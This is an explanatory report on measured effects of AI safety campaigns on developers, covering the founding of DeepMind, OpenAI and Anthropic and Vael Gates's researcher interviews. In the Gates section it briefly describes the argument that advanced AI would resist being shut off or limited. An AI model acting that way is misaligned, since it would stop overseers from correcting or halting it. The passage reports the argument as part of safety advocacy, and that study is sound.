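# Measured effects of AI safety campaigns on what AI developers do

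## What counts as a change in developer behavior, and how to trace it to a campaign

A safety persuasion campaign is an organized attempt to change what AI developers do through argument, publicity or social pressure, without legal force. "Developer" can mean a company that builds AI models or a person who does the research and engineering. Campaigners mostly target frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which train models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. They have asked these companies to test models for dangerous abilities, publish safety plans and slow down. They have asked individual researchers to move from capabilities work, which aims to make AI systems able to do more, to alignment work, which aims to make those systems pursue what their designers intend.

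*The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* (Frazier, 2024) describes the campaigners as a loose international group who share a fear that AI will end humanity or at least worsen existing harms. Many joined through effective altruism, a movement that grew up around Oxford in the 2010s and applies philosophical argument to charitable giving. Some work at AI companies, so they are sometimes colleagues of the people they want to persuade. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over the past decade urging elite institutions to take the danger seriously, and that the people they supported found jobs in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Some groups have recently turned to the wider public. One of them, ControlAI, got 1.6 million views from a single paid YouTube collaboration.

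Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, surveyed the methods that AI researchers and their allies used between 2013 and 2019: private talks with decision-makers, open letters, new research institutes, boycotts, and strikes. He attributed much of their success to the scarcity of skilled people, whom companies were competing to hire and keep. In one case, in April 2018, 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, because they feared that its center with an arms company would develop autonomous weapons. KAIST soon said that it would not work on such weapons. The boycott stopped a weapons project if KAIST had planned one, but otherwise it only obtained a reassurance.

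### Five outcomes for companies and one for individuals

The KAIST case is hard to interpret because making a public statement is different from changing practice. Companies can respond to a campaign in at least five ways.

| Outcome | What it looks like | Why nothing further need follow |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | An executive warns that AI could cause a catastrophe | Talk costs little and binds nobody |
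| Signature | A company puts its name to a letter or pledge | The text may be vague, or describe what the company does already |
| Published policy | A company posts the tests it intends to run and its response to a bad result | Staff may lack the time, money or authority to carry it out |
| Practice | Staff run the tests, and managers hold back a model that fails | A company can test every model and still build the next one as fast as before |
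| Pace | Longer gaps between models, or smaller training runs | A rival may take the lead, leaving the field as a whole no slower |

Researchers can partly measure how well companies keep the commitments they sign. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made in 2023. The average score was 53% overall and 17% for the promise to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). The scores reflected only what companies disclosed, so a company with excellent but secret security would also have scored poorly.

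Published policies raise a similar problem. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve companies issued frontier safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded these frameworks against risk-management standards from industries such as aviation, and the median score was 18%. The scores cover only what the companies wrote. Outside checks on whether companies follow their frameworks remain limited, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, partly because no standardized external audits exist.

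Scholars of organizations call the gap between stated policy and daily work "decoupling", and it does not require bad faith. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) lists other causes, including unclear mandates, under-resourced roles, performance targets that ignore ethics, and responsibility spread over so many teams that nobody holds it. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) describes another kind, means-ends decoupling, in which staff faithfully carry out a practice that does not serve its purpose. For example, a company might run every test it promised, but with tests too weak to find the danger. That would still be a change in behavior, whether or not it made anyone safer.

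Nor do the five outcomes form a ladder that companies climb in order. A company could quietly delay a model without having signed anything.

For individuals, the outcome to look for is a job change, which includes taking a post, leaving one or turning one down. Whether the change counts as a success depends on who is judging it. If a researcher joins OpenAI to work on safety, a career program that wanted people there would count that as a success, while a campaigner who thinks safety staff help the company build faster would count it as a loss.

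### One sequence of events, two explanations

Suppose a group of scientists publishes a letter in March asking AI companies to let outsiders test new models before release. In June, a hypothetical company called Alder publishes a testing policy. In September, it releases its next model, two months later than the press had expected.

The public facts fit two explanations. In one, the letter worked because Alder's engineers signed it and the chief executive feared losing them, so the board ordered a policy and waited for the testers to finish. In the other, the letter changed nothing. Alder's lawyers had drafted the policy in January because a large customer required one, and the company spent the two months repairing a failed training run.

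They differ in the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the campaign. The effect of the letter is the difference between what Alder did and what it would have done if it had never received the letter. Nobody can observe what Alder would have done, so every method of tracing influence has to approximate it.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Random assignment gives the best estimate of what would have happened without a message. Researchers randomly divide people into groups and show the message to only one, so that on average the groups differ in nothing else. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and randomly assigned each to read one of three warnings about technology or a neutral magazine article. The experts rated nine statements before and after reading. Concern about AI rose slightly, but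 not by enough to distinguish the effect from chance. Only 87 people got past the reading, roughly 22 per text if they divided evenly, which is too few to detect a modest effect. The result is evidence against large, immediate changes of opinion, but gives little evidence against smaller or slower ones.

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) came closer to measuring conduct. It put 11 workplace dilemmas to 105 professional developers and 63 students, about half of whom had first seen the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. The code made no significant difference on any dilemma. Students who brought up the Volkswagen scandal, in which software cheated emissions tests, were less willing to write such software, and none of them said they would. This result is more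 encouraging but deserves less trust, because the study did not assign students to learn about the scandal, and people who follow such news may be more scrupulous to begin with.

Experiments can also simulate competition between AI companies. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people recruited online played rival companies and chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. They could see both players' progress. The experimenters varied how high the risk of a private setback could get, but they didn't randomly assign who fell behind. That depended on how the game went, so the causal claim in the title is less secure than a reader might assume.

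All three experiments measured opinions, hypothetical choices or moves in a game. The method doesn't work for real companies because there are few frontier companies and they watch one another closely, so a letter sent to one soon reaches the others.

A before-and-after comparison uses the past to stand in for what would have happened without the campaign. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) polled a Harvard audience before and after an hour-long event at which Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that advanced AI could kill everyone. Among the 89 people whose responses they could match, the average estimate of the probability of catastrophe rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The short interval is a strength, since little else happens in an hour to change someone's mind about AI. But there was no control group,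 and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who have just heard an argument may feel some pressure to report that it moved them. The survey also covered only beliefs and did not track what the audience later did at work.

Over months, past behavior becomes a poor guide to what companies would have done without a campaign, because the industry would have changed anyway. Frazier judged from the continuing flow of new models that the 2023 open letter asking for a pause had done nothing to slow AI. Continued releases do rule out a pause, but they would look much the same if the letter had delayed each company by three weeks. A better design compares the change at companies a campaign targeted with the change at companies it didn't, which works if the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. With so few companies, researchers mostly have to assume this because they can't easily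 check it.

Documents can show why a company made a particular decision. A draft of Alder's policy dated January would be nearly conclusive evidence that the letter did not prompt the policy, while board minutes from April that discuss the letter would suggest that it did. Even those minutes would not show whether the company would have made the change later anyway, since a company that acted in June because of a letter might have acted in August without one.

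Testimony about motives is weaker evidence, because witnesses forget and have reputations to protect. *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026) is an unusually frank account by a former researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI. Ngo admits that prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. His account is most useful as evidence of his own motives, since he has no clear memory of whether the team behind ChatGPT justified its launch in safety terms.

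Self-reports of what influenced people are the easiest evidence to collect and probably the most common. For example, a career program might ask former participants whether it changed their plans. They can reliably report that they attended, and perhaps that an argument struck them. But they cannot observe the career they would have had otherwise, and they usually know which answer the program's staff hope for. Ngo argues more generally that the past could have gone so many ways that people can nearly always find a version in which their own choice helped. Self-reports are therefore good for discovering how a campaign influences people but bad for measuring how much.

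### Recurring threats to inference

Non-response is the share of people asked who did not answer, and a high rate can make a survey's result unreliable. Field emailed about 1,090 people, and roughly one in ten answered. Of those, 77% (about 85 people) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The figure for the whole group would be 8% if everyone else disagreed and 98% if everyone else agreed. Neither extreme is believable, but the answers alone can't narrow the range, and Field notes that experts already interested in safety may have been more likely to reply.

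A common mistake with companies is to count a pledge as a change when it only describes existing practice. If a company already ran the tests it pledges to run, its signature shows agreement but no change in behavior. Checking for this is tedious because it means comparing each clause of the pledge with what the company was doing the month before.

Rival causes are harder to rule out, because campaigns and other events happen at the same time. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) attributed an intense internal debate about speed to that burst of progress. An employee who called for caution that week might have been responding to years of warnings or to the new model. Quite possibly it was both, and the warnings shaped how the employee interpreted what the model could do. In that case, it may be impossible to say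 how much each contributed. An accident or a lawsuit can make a campaign's effect hard to isolate in the same way.

Companies can also influence what campaigns ask of them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that technology companies that are quick to call for regulation often play a decisive part in writing it, to their own advantage. That argument concerns statutes, but voluntary pledges are at least as open to company influence, because campaigners who want signatures have good reason to ask companies beforehand what they would sign. If Alder's staff helped draft the March letter, Alder was partly following its own terms when it complied in June.

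Restraint leaves almost no record, which biases the evidence against the campaigns. In a comment under Ngo's post, a member of a Prague research group recalled that in early 2023 the group had discussed several promising ways to make language models more capable but had published nothing about them. Similarly, profile pages show which researchers took jobs at AI companies, but not which ones turned them down.

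### The backfire hypothesis

A campaign backfires when its effect is the opposite of its aim. Critics say that safety campaigns, by describing AI as the most consequential technology in history, drew people and money into building it and gave companies a reason to race. Racing means developing faster or less carefully because a rival might get there first. The physicist Michael Nielsen made an early version of this claim in posts preserved in Issawiki's *Unintended consequences of AI safety advocacy argument against AI safety*. He said that many of the most talented people he knew working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work, seemed to have become interested partly through safety arguments. He thought this had probably sped up progress while doing little to make the systems safe.

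*The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities?* suggests that technically gifted people who hear the warning may conclude that the work is irresistible, or inevitable, or a race, and take it up for those reasons. This mechanism is plausible. Safety research is another possible route. In *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, the blogger henryaj gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people's ratings steer a model's answers. Researchers worried about AI developed it for alignment, and it turned out to be essential to useful chatbots. Most of Ngo's evidence is of this second kind and concerns what safety researchers did once inside the companies. It bears on letters, books and talks only insofar as they brought those researchers in.

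The main reply comes from *"Pessimization" is Just Ordinary Failure*, which responds to Ngo's earlier writing on the subject and argues that activists gather where they expect trouble, so they will seem involved in harms that would have happened without them. It grants that some listeners understood that AI was huge but not that it was a threat. Still, it argues that without the safety movement, optimists who barely noticed the risks would have dominated the field. henryaj, who argues the other side, concedes that "the counterfactual is unknown".

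The claim that a campaign backfired would be stronger if a founder had written a private letter, before the company existed, naming the warnings as the reason for starting it, and stronger still if the founder already had another career. The claim would be weaker if the founder had been raising money for AI before encountering the arguments, or if engineers who had never heard them were joining at the same rate. Both sides also have to judge good and bad effects by the same standard. Another commenter under Ngo's post called it "accounting fraud" to treat one's good effects as counterfactual and one's bad effects as inevitable. Critics of the campaigns can do the reverse, treating the campaigns' bad effects as counterfactual and their good effects as inevitable.

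The size of a backfire is harder to establish than its existence, but how far behind the next competitor was gives a rough guide. If a team with no connection to the safety movement was six months from the same advance, the people who joined the field because of the warnings brought it forward by about six months, unless their own progress had spurred that team on. If nobody else was willing to fund the work, they may have brought it forward by years.

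## Safety warnings and the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic

The best-documented case that safety warnings backfired is the founding of three frontier AI companies: DeepMind in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021. People who feared advanced AI helped start or finance all three, which then competed to build it. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) reconstructed this history in *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 80 executives, scientists and entrepreneurs. They called it a paradox that some of the people working hardest to build AI also profess the greatest fear of it.

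Each founding also led to the next. Google bought DeepMind, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman then started OpenAI partly because they did not trust Google. Anthropic's founders were OpenAI researchers who had fallen out with its leadership. A little help to DeepMind in 2010 could therefore have had large effects later, but only if DeepMind needed it.

### DeepMind and the introduction to Peter Thiel

In 2010 the neuroscientist Demis Hassabis and two colleagues in Britain were looking for money to fund DeepMind, which would try to build AGI. Few investors were interested, because half a century of research had produced nothing close to a human brain. All three founders had some connection to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to Metz and colleagues, Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to the investor Peter Thiel.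 Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million (roughly $2.25 million), making him DeepMind's first major backer. The founders believed they were in a unique position to protect the world from AGI's risks because they understood them.

Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, gives Yudkowsky a larger role, writing that he also inspired one of DeepMind's co-founders and strongly influenced Thiel's early AI investments.

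Altman, who runs OpenAI, went further in a February 2023 post, which Smoking Robot (2023) reproduced. He wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else", and credited him with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind raise money when hardly anyone took the goal seriously, and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman is well placed to know what influenced him. But he was responding to a man who blamed people like him for humanity's likely end, and it is tempting to tell such a critic that he helped cause the problem, whether or not it is true. According to *DoomsdAI*, DT Next's reprint of a 2025 New York Times profile, Altman also suggested that Yudkowsky might deserve a Nobel Peace Prize, so it is hard to know how seriously he meant any of this.

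There is little doubt that the introduction to Thiel happened, but it is less clear that it counts as the effect of a warning. Yudkowsky first wanted to build AGI himself, and his institute's first aim was to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring better morals. By 2005 he was working on "friendly AI" that would care about human well-being, and he only gradually came to think this might be impossible. Someone who met his ideas early may have picked up his enthusiasm for AI without the alarm. That would still be an effect of the movement that grew up around him, but it would tell us little about how people respond to hearing that AI could kill everyone.

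Thiel does not seem to have invested out of fear either. *Book review*, a LessWrong post on Sebastian Mallaby's DeepMind history *The Infinity Machine*, says Thiel was comfortable with the deal partly because it was a contrarian bet. Shortform's (2026) summary of a podcast interview with Mallaby gives much of the credit to Luke Nosek, a partner at Thiel's firm, who championed DeepMind when most people saw AI as a dead end. Hassabis told Metz and colleagues that he had spent a year preparing for the meeting and planned to win Thiel over by talking about chess. Given that determination, he might well have reached Thiel by another route, but it is much more doubtful that he could have found a different investor in 2010 if Thiel had said no.

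Musk's investment in DeepMind is a clearer example of fear of AI leading someone to fund it. About two years after the Thiel deal, Musk told Hassabis over lunch at SpaceX that he wanted to colonize Mars as a refuge from dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that the plan would work unless superintelligent machines followed people there. Musk had not thought of that, and he soon invested to be closer to the technology. But the warning came from a founder who was building AGI and clearly stood to benefit from a rich supporter.

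### *Superintelligence*, Puerto Rico and the OpenAI emails

The arguments reached a wider audience in 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*. Bostrom argued that people might be unable to control a machine much smarter than themselves, and that the first project to build one might gain enough of a lead to shape the whole future. He also warned that a race would tempt competitors to skimp on safety, and he recommended collaboration. A reader who accepted the point about the first project but doubted that rivals would collaborate could see a reason to hurry. Musk publicly recommended the book that summer. In a February 2015 blog post, Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator, called it the best thing he had seen on the subject.

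In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, brought AI researchers and safety advocates together in Puerto Rico. The resulting open letter called for more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, but not for anyone to slow down. Musk attended, signed, and gave $10 million for research grants, so the campaign achieved its own aims within weeks. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists him with Altman and Bill Gates among the prominent people who spoke about AI risk in this period.

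Musk and Altman launched OpenAI eleven months after the conference. Musk had already read Bostrom and invested in DeepMind out of worry about AI before the conference. It may have strengthened his concern or introduced him to useful people, but the order of events alone can't show that it did more.

The founders' emails are better evidence because they were private and written at the time. On May 25, 2015, Altman told Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes the exchange, which became public through Musk's lawsuit. Altman proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, in which a nonprofit would hold the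 technology on the world's behalf and the people who built it would get startup-like pay. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

Altman's email to Musk, written before OpenAI was founded, is close to the kind of private evidence that would convincingly show that safety warnings backfired. But it does not mention Yudkowsky, Bostrom or any particular warning. Altman was also writing to a rich man whose fears he knew, so he had reason to present the idea in terms Musk would like. The email shows which argument Altman expected to persuade Musk, and perhaps also what Altman believed.

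A month later Altman sent Musk a fuller plan, in which safety would be "a first-class requirement". In the same message, he advised waiting until the lab was under way to release a public letter on AI regulation that the two had been discussing, and he offered to leave Musk off as a signatory. Musk answered, "Agree on all." Awkwardly for both men, this meant delaying an effort to restrain AI developers, at least for a while, so that they could start a lab of their own.

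Whatever Musk's motives, the emails show OpenAI racing its competitors almost from the start. In November 2015 Musk insisted on announcing a $1 billion funding commitment because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. On launch day Altman reported that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's recruits large counteroffers, and asked to raise everyone's pay. By February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind caused him "extreme mental stress", that a DeepMind victory would be very bad news, and that OpenAI needed to achieve something significant within six to nine months.

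The emails also suggest that the mission helped OpenAI hire. It first offered the founding team salaries of $175,000, then added $100,000 the day after the launch, along with some Y Combinator stock. One member of the team had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI lab. People who turn down that much money usually have another strong reason for their choice. But OpenAI also promised open research and wide sharing of the benefits, and its recruits may have cared more about those than about safety.

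Safety funders also gave money directly. Open Philanthropy, a major backer of AI safety work, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, compared with at least $38 million from Musk in total. Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board. According to an adviser's notes from that year, Altman said Karnofsky disliked the move toward a for-profit company and might offer more if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Altman mentioned $100 million. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, so the safety movement had helped pay for OpenAI's early growth but did not have enough money to keep it on its original nonprofit terms.

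Less idealistic motives also contributed to OpenAI's founding. Metz and colleagues report that Musk was angry at losing his stake and his influence when Google bought DeepMind. Hagey writes that Thiel's complaints about technological stagnation nudged Altman toward ambitious engineering projects, and that their conversations about DeepMind's progress contributed to the idea for OpenAI. In late 2017 Musk tried to take control of OpenAI and combine it with Tesla, and he left when the other founders resisted. He may still have sincerely feared that AI would end up in the wrong hands and believed that he was the right person to control it.

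### What the founders said under oath

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, claiming that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, had betrayed its nonprofit mission. At the trial in Oakland in April 2026, Musk testified that OpenAI exists because Google co-founder Larry Page once called him a "specieist", meaning someone who prefers humans to digital forms of life. On the first day of testimony, Musk said he had concluded that Page was not taking the risks seriously, and that he and Altman had set out to keep AI away from "the bad guys" (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*).

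Metz and colleagues place the quarrel at Musk's birthday party in July 2015, after Altman had proposed the lab in May and Musk had agreed to the outline in June. If that date is right, the insult may have strengthened Musk's resolve, but it did not produce the idea. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk dates the argument to 2013, which would fit the testimony better.

Musk had a large stake in his version, because he was seeking more than $150 billion in damages and owned a competing AI company, xAI. William Savitt, OpenAI's lead lawyer, told the jury that Musk had lost a power struggle and was motivated by "sour grapes". In cross-examination, Savitt implied that Musk worried about safety most when someone else was in charge, and did not address the dangers of AGI, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*.

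Altman's position was also self-interested. He testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it, and that OpenAI could have raised enough money to develop safe and powerful AI only with a for-profit structure. Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's honesty and brought up OpenAI's dealings with companies in which he held a stake, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*.

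Musk and Altman both describe OpenAI's origins as a matter of safety. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between bitter opponents usually is, because both men gained from this account. It let Musk accuse the others of betraying a noble mission, and it let Altman say he had kept to it. The 2015 emails are better evidence that they intended OpenAI as a counterweight to Google.

On May 18, 2026, the jury found after two hours that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. It did not rule on the merits (Fortune, 2026). The jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its finding and dismissed the claims, and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, DW reported.

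### Anthropic and the case for staying ahead

Dario Amodei, a researcher with ties to effective altruism, led OpenAI's work on GPT-3, the large language model it released in 2020. Metz and colleagues report that he disliked the Microsoft deal because he thought it was making OpenAI too commercial. Five people told them that he and others had asked the board to push Altman out, and had left when that failed. In 2021, a group of about 15 engineers and scientists started Anthropic, which was supposed to build AI under very tight controls.

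Amodei has disputed part of this account. On Lex Fridman's podcast in November 2024, he said it was false that he left because of Microsoft, and noted that he had worked on commercializing GPT-3. He said that what mattered was how a company goes about commercialization, and that pursuing his own vision with people he trusted was more productive than continuing to argue with someone else's. He has an interest in making the split sound principled, just as the people who talked to the Times may have had an interest in making it sound like a failed coup. In both accounts, the group left over how to build powerful AI, and none of them decided to stop building it.

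If safety warnings backfired in Anthropic's case, they therefore did so in a different way. Its founders were already among the world's most accomplished capabilities researchers. Without their safety concerns, they would probably have stayed at OpenAI or moved to Google and trained much the same models there. Their concerns did more to increase the number of competing companies than the number of people developing models.

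In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic argued that it needed to work at the frontier because the most serious safety problems might appear only in highly capable systems, and some safety techniques work only on large models. It also argued that a company at the frontier can influence industry norms and government decisions. Amodei hopes this will lead to a "race to the top", in which rivals copy one another's safety practices. Anthropic showed some early restraint when it trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic began selling Claude within months.

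Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to operate computers, and led an internal research infrastructure team before quitting in the late summer of 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) argues that Anthropic's good intentions led it astray. If employees believe that Anthropic is likelier than its rivals to do good, they have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and compromises on safety become easier to justify. Zarkesh describes a company that was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, then aimed to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward, and finally came to favor faster progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. During this shift, it dropped a commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions.

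Anthropic justifies its speed partly by its distrust of whoever would otherwise lead, which gives its staff a reason to keep distrusting those rivals. Zarkesh writes that the more charitably Anthropic views its competitors, the harder it becomes to defend its own acceleration on safety grounds. On this view, the distrust that led to the company's founding also makes agreements to slow down harder to reach.

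Zarkesh thinks that Anthropic has sped up the AI race considerably. He says it advanced the frontier itself, pressured OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI, and helped Chinese companies through distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another's. These are serious charges from someone who knows the company, and he says it was deeply unsettling to think that work he had been proud of might have done harm. But he gives no estimate in the letter of how much time any of this saved. He joined more than three years after Anthropic was founded, so his account of its early doubts is secondhand. OpenAI and Google might also have turned to self-improvement at about the same time anyway, since automating research is attractive to any company that pays researchers.

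In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026) similarly infers from Anthropic's conduct that it plans to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then use its lead to do alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. If so, the strategy would increase competition and gain very little time for the research.

### How much earlier the race began

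By the end of 2012, competition for AI talent no longer depended on fears about AI. That fall Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and two graduate students published results showing that a neural network could recognize everyday objects with surprising accuracy. The Chinese company Baidu offered them $12 million to join it. They held an auction instead, in which DeepMind gave up early, Microsoft dropped out later, and Google won with a bid of $44 million. Google and Facebook were soon trying to buy DeepMind, and Google eventually paid $650 million for it. Thiel had stopped investing in DeepMind by then because AI had become too expensive and too mainstream for him.

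This limits how much the introduction to Thiel can have achieved. If Hassabis had found no backer in 2010, he could probably have raised money two or three years later, when large companies were paying tens of millions of dollars for three researchers. The introduction might therefore have brought DeepMind forward by about two or three years. Google would have been working on neural networks in the meantime even without DeepMind, though perhaps with less interest in AGI.

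OpenAI's effect was probably larger, because it bet on making models bigger when DeepMind, its best-funded rival, did not. The LessWrong review of Mallaby's book recounts that Hassabis and his colleagues looked down on OpenAI's work as brute force, and that DeepMind fell behind for a while after underestimating, around 2019, how much models would improve with size. Without OpenAI, very large language models might have come later, but not much later. Google researchers had published the transformer, the network design these models use, in 2017. Microsoft announced a language model with 17 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in February 2020, a few months before OpenAI presented GPT-3 with 175 billion. Google demonstrated LaMDA, a conversational model, in May 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT, but chose not to open it to the public.

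Google thus had much of the technology but was less willing to release it. After ChatGPT came out, Google rushed to release its own chatbot, and its share price fell 11% in three months. A reasonable guess is that OpenAI brought the public race forward by one to three years. Nobody has measured this, and the guess could be too low because OpenAI's earlier models had already led the rivals used here for comparison to move faster.

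The safety movement is responsible for only part of that acceleration. If there was an even chance that a company like OpenAI would have appeared without the warnings, they account for half of it, or an expected one year of a two-year acceleration. If Musk and Altman would have found a reason to build AGI in any case, the warnings account for much less. The emails are consistent with both views, because Altman clearly wanted to lead an enormous project and clearly talked about AI's dangers to get one started.

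Anthropic could have sped up the AI race, as Zarkesh alleges, but it did not start it. Microsoft was already funding OpenAI when Anthropic was founded, and ChatGPT reached the public before Claude. Anthropic's effect on the speed of the race is harder to estimate than OpenAI's because several companies were by then pushing one another to move faster.

### What safety-minded founders did differently

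The effect of the warnings also depends on who would have led the field without them. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu were all bidding for AI talent by 2012 or soon after, and none of them was founded out of concern about superintelligence.

When DeepMind's founders sold the company, they insisted that nobody use their technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee any AGI. Facebook offered them more money but would not accept these conditions. The founders gave up the extra money for the sake of safety and sold to Google, which accepted the conditions.

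The protections themselves were less impressive. DeepMind's ethics board first met on August 14, 2015, more than a year after the sale, in a conference room just outside Musk's office at SpaceX. Musk had agreed to the plan for a rival lab seven weeks earlier.

OpenAI's founders planned a similar check. In November 2015 Altman proposed bylaws that would require the company to get its board's consent before releasing any technology that might endanger humanity. In November 2023, directors who no longer trusted Altman tried to remove him, but investors and employees objected, and the directors gave way after five days. The dispute was an imperfect test of the plan because it was not about releasing a particular model, but it showed that a nonprofit board had trouble overruling a company worth tens of billions of dollars.

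Days after the board's retreat, OpenAI researcher Joshua Achiam (2023) wrote that Altman's record on safety was far from perfect but better than most alternatives, and better by "a huge margin" than the next most likely outcomes. He disclosed that he stood to gain financially from OpenAI's success, and recalled that in 2019 he had strongly opposed commercializing AI because of what the incentives might do to the company. He may have changed his mind because of what he saw there, or because the incentives had the effect he had feared.

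The evidence for Anthropic is better, partly because some of it comes from critics who object to the company's overall strategy and so have little reason to flatter it. Zarkesh credits Anthropic with valuable alignment research and important precedents on transparency, and more recently with letting outside evaluators work inside the company, delaying its next large training run and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety. CA23 concludes that Anthropic has probably caused competitors to improve some of their safety practices, and considers its models clearly better behaved than OpenAI's.

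Whether these benefits outweigh a year or two of lost time depends on what people could have done with that time. Anthropic's reasoning implies that extra years with weak models would have been of limited use, because the important problems show up only in strong ones. A critic can answer that governments, universities and outside researchers also needed those years, and that much of their work does not require a frontier model.

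## Interviews, calls and surveys aimed at machine-learning researchers

Most people who build AI are employees or academics, unlike Hassabis, Musk and Altman, who each had the drive or the money to start a company. Campaigners have tried to reach these employees and academics too, through interviews, calls, essays and surveys. The organizers often recorded how many people they approached, and some followed up months later to ask what had changed.

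### Gates's interviews

In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and found the other five through informal recommendations. Gates used the interviews both to collect opinions and to present the case that advanced AI could be dangerous.

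Gates first argued that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates then argued that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off or limiting them, since a system that is off cannot achieve any goal.

The researchers were split on both. Some expected developers to solve the alignment problem in the normal course of building AI, or to catch any failure in testing before release. Others replied that humans are also badly aligned with one another, or that nobody would give a system an objective that made it resist being turned off. About three quarters thought AGI would arrive eventually, and 22% thought it never would. Gates found that believing in AGI was nearly a precondition for worrying about it.

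The transcripts contain one sign of persuasion that does not rely on anyone's memory. Of the 30 researchers who said at some point that AGI would never happen, nine also estimated when it might. Gates's team checked the order in four of these conversations, and in each the estimate came after the denial. Some of the nine may have given an estimate only because the interviewer kept asking, but others probably did reconsider.

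Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers to ask whether the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs and whether it had caused them to take any new actions in their work. Of the 82 who replied, 51% (about 42 people) said yes to the first question and 15% (about 12) said yes to the second. Even if the interview had no effect on the other 15 interviewees, the shares for all 97 would still be about 43% and 12%.

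The replies came in before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so the launch cannot explain them. But the same person made the arguments and later asked whether they had a lasting effect, and researchers who had enjoyed the conversation may have given generous answers. Gates also had no comparison group of researchers who had talked about something else.

Answers to the question about new actions also didn't show what the actions were for. A yes could mean that a researcher had started a safety project, mentioned the subject to a colleague, or begun working harder on AGI because the conversation had made it seem more likely. There is no evidence that anyone did the last of these, but the follow-up could not have detected it, and it is a risk for a campaign that has to convince people AGI is possible before they will worry about it.

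### Why the interested researchers did not act

Gates recorded answers from 55 of the researchers about whether they would work on alignment. Thirteen were potentially interested, and three were already doing it. None of the people who later reported a new action at work had expressed interest during the interview.

This may be partly chance. If interested researchers acted at the same 15% rate as everyone else, about two of the 13 would have acted on average, and the chance that none did would be roughly one in eight. The comparison is also incomplete because Gates asked the question more often in later interviews and tended to skip it with people who had rejected the arguments, to avoid frustrating them. Many researchers therefore had no chance to express an interest.

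Gates also came to suspect that researchers had misunderstood the question. When asked whether they would work on alignment, they may have considered whether their job left them free to take on a new topic, and whether any alignment problem was close to their existing work. Almost all of the 13 said they would need to learn more first, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive. Someone who truthfully said no to alignment research might still take a much smaller new action at work, such as bringing up the subject at a lab meeting.

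A better predictor was whether people said during the interview that they had changed their mind about something. Gates asked 58 people, and 24 said they had. Those 24 were considerably more likely to report a lasting effect months later (a correlation of 0.49), and nobody who said no reported a new action. But both answers were self-reports to the same person, so some of the correlation may just reflect how agreeable the researchers were.

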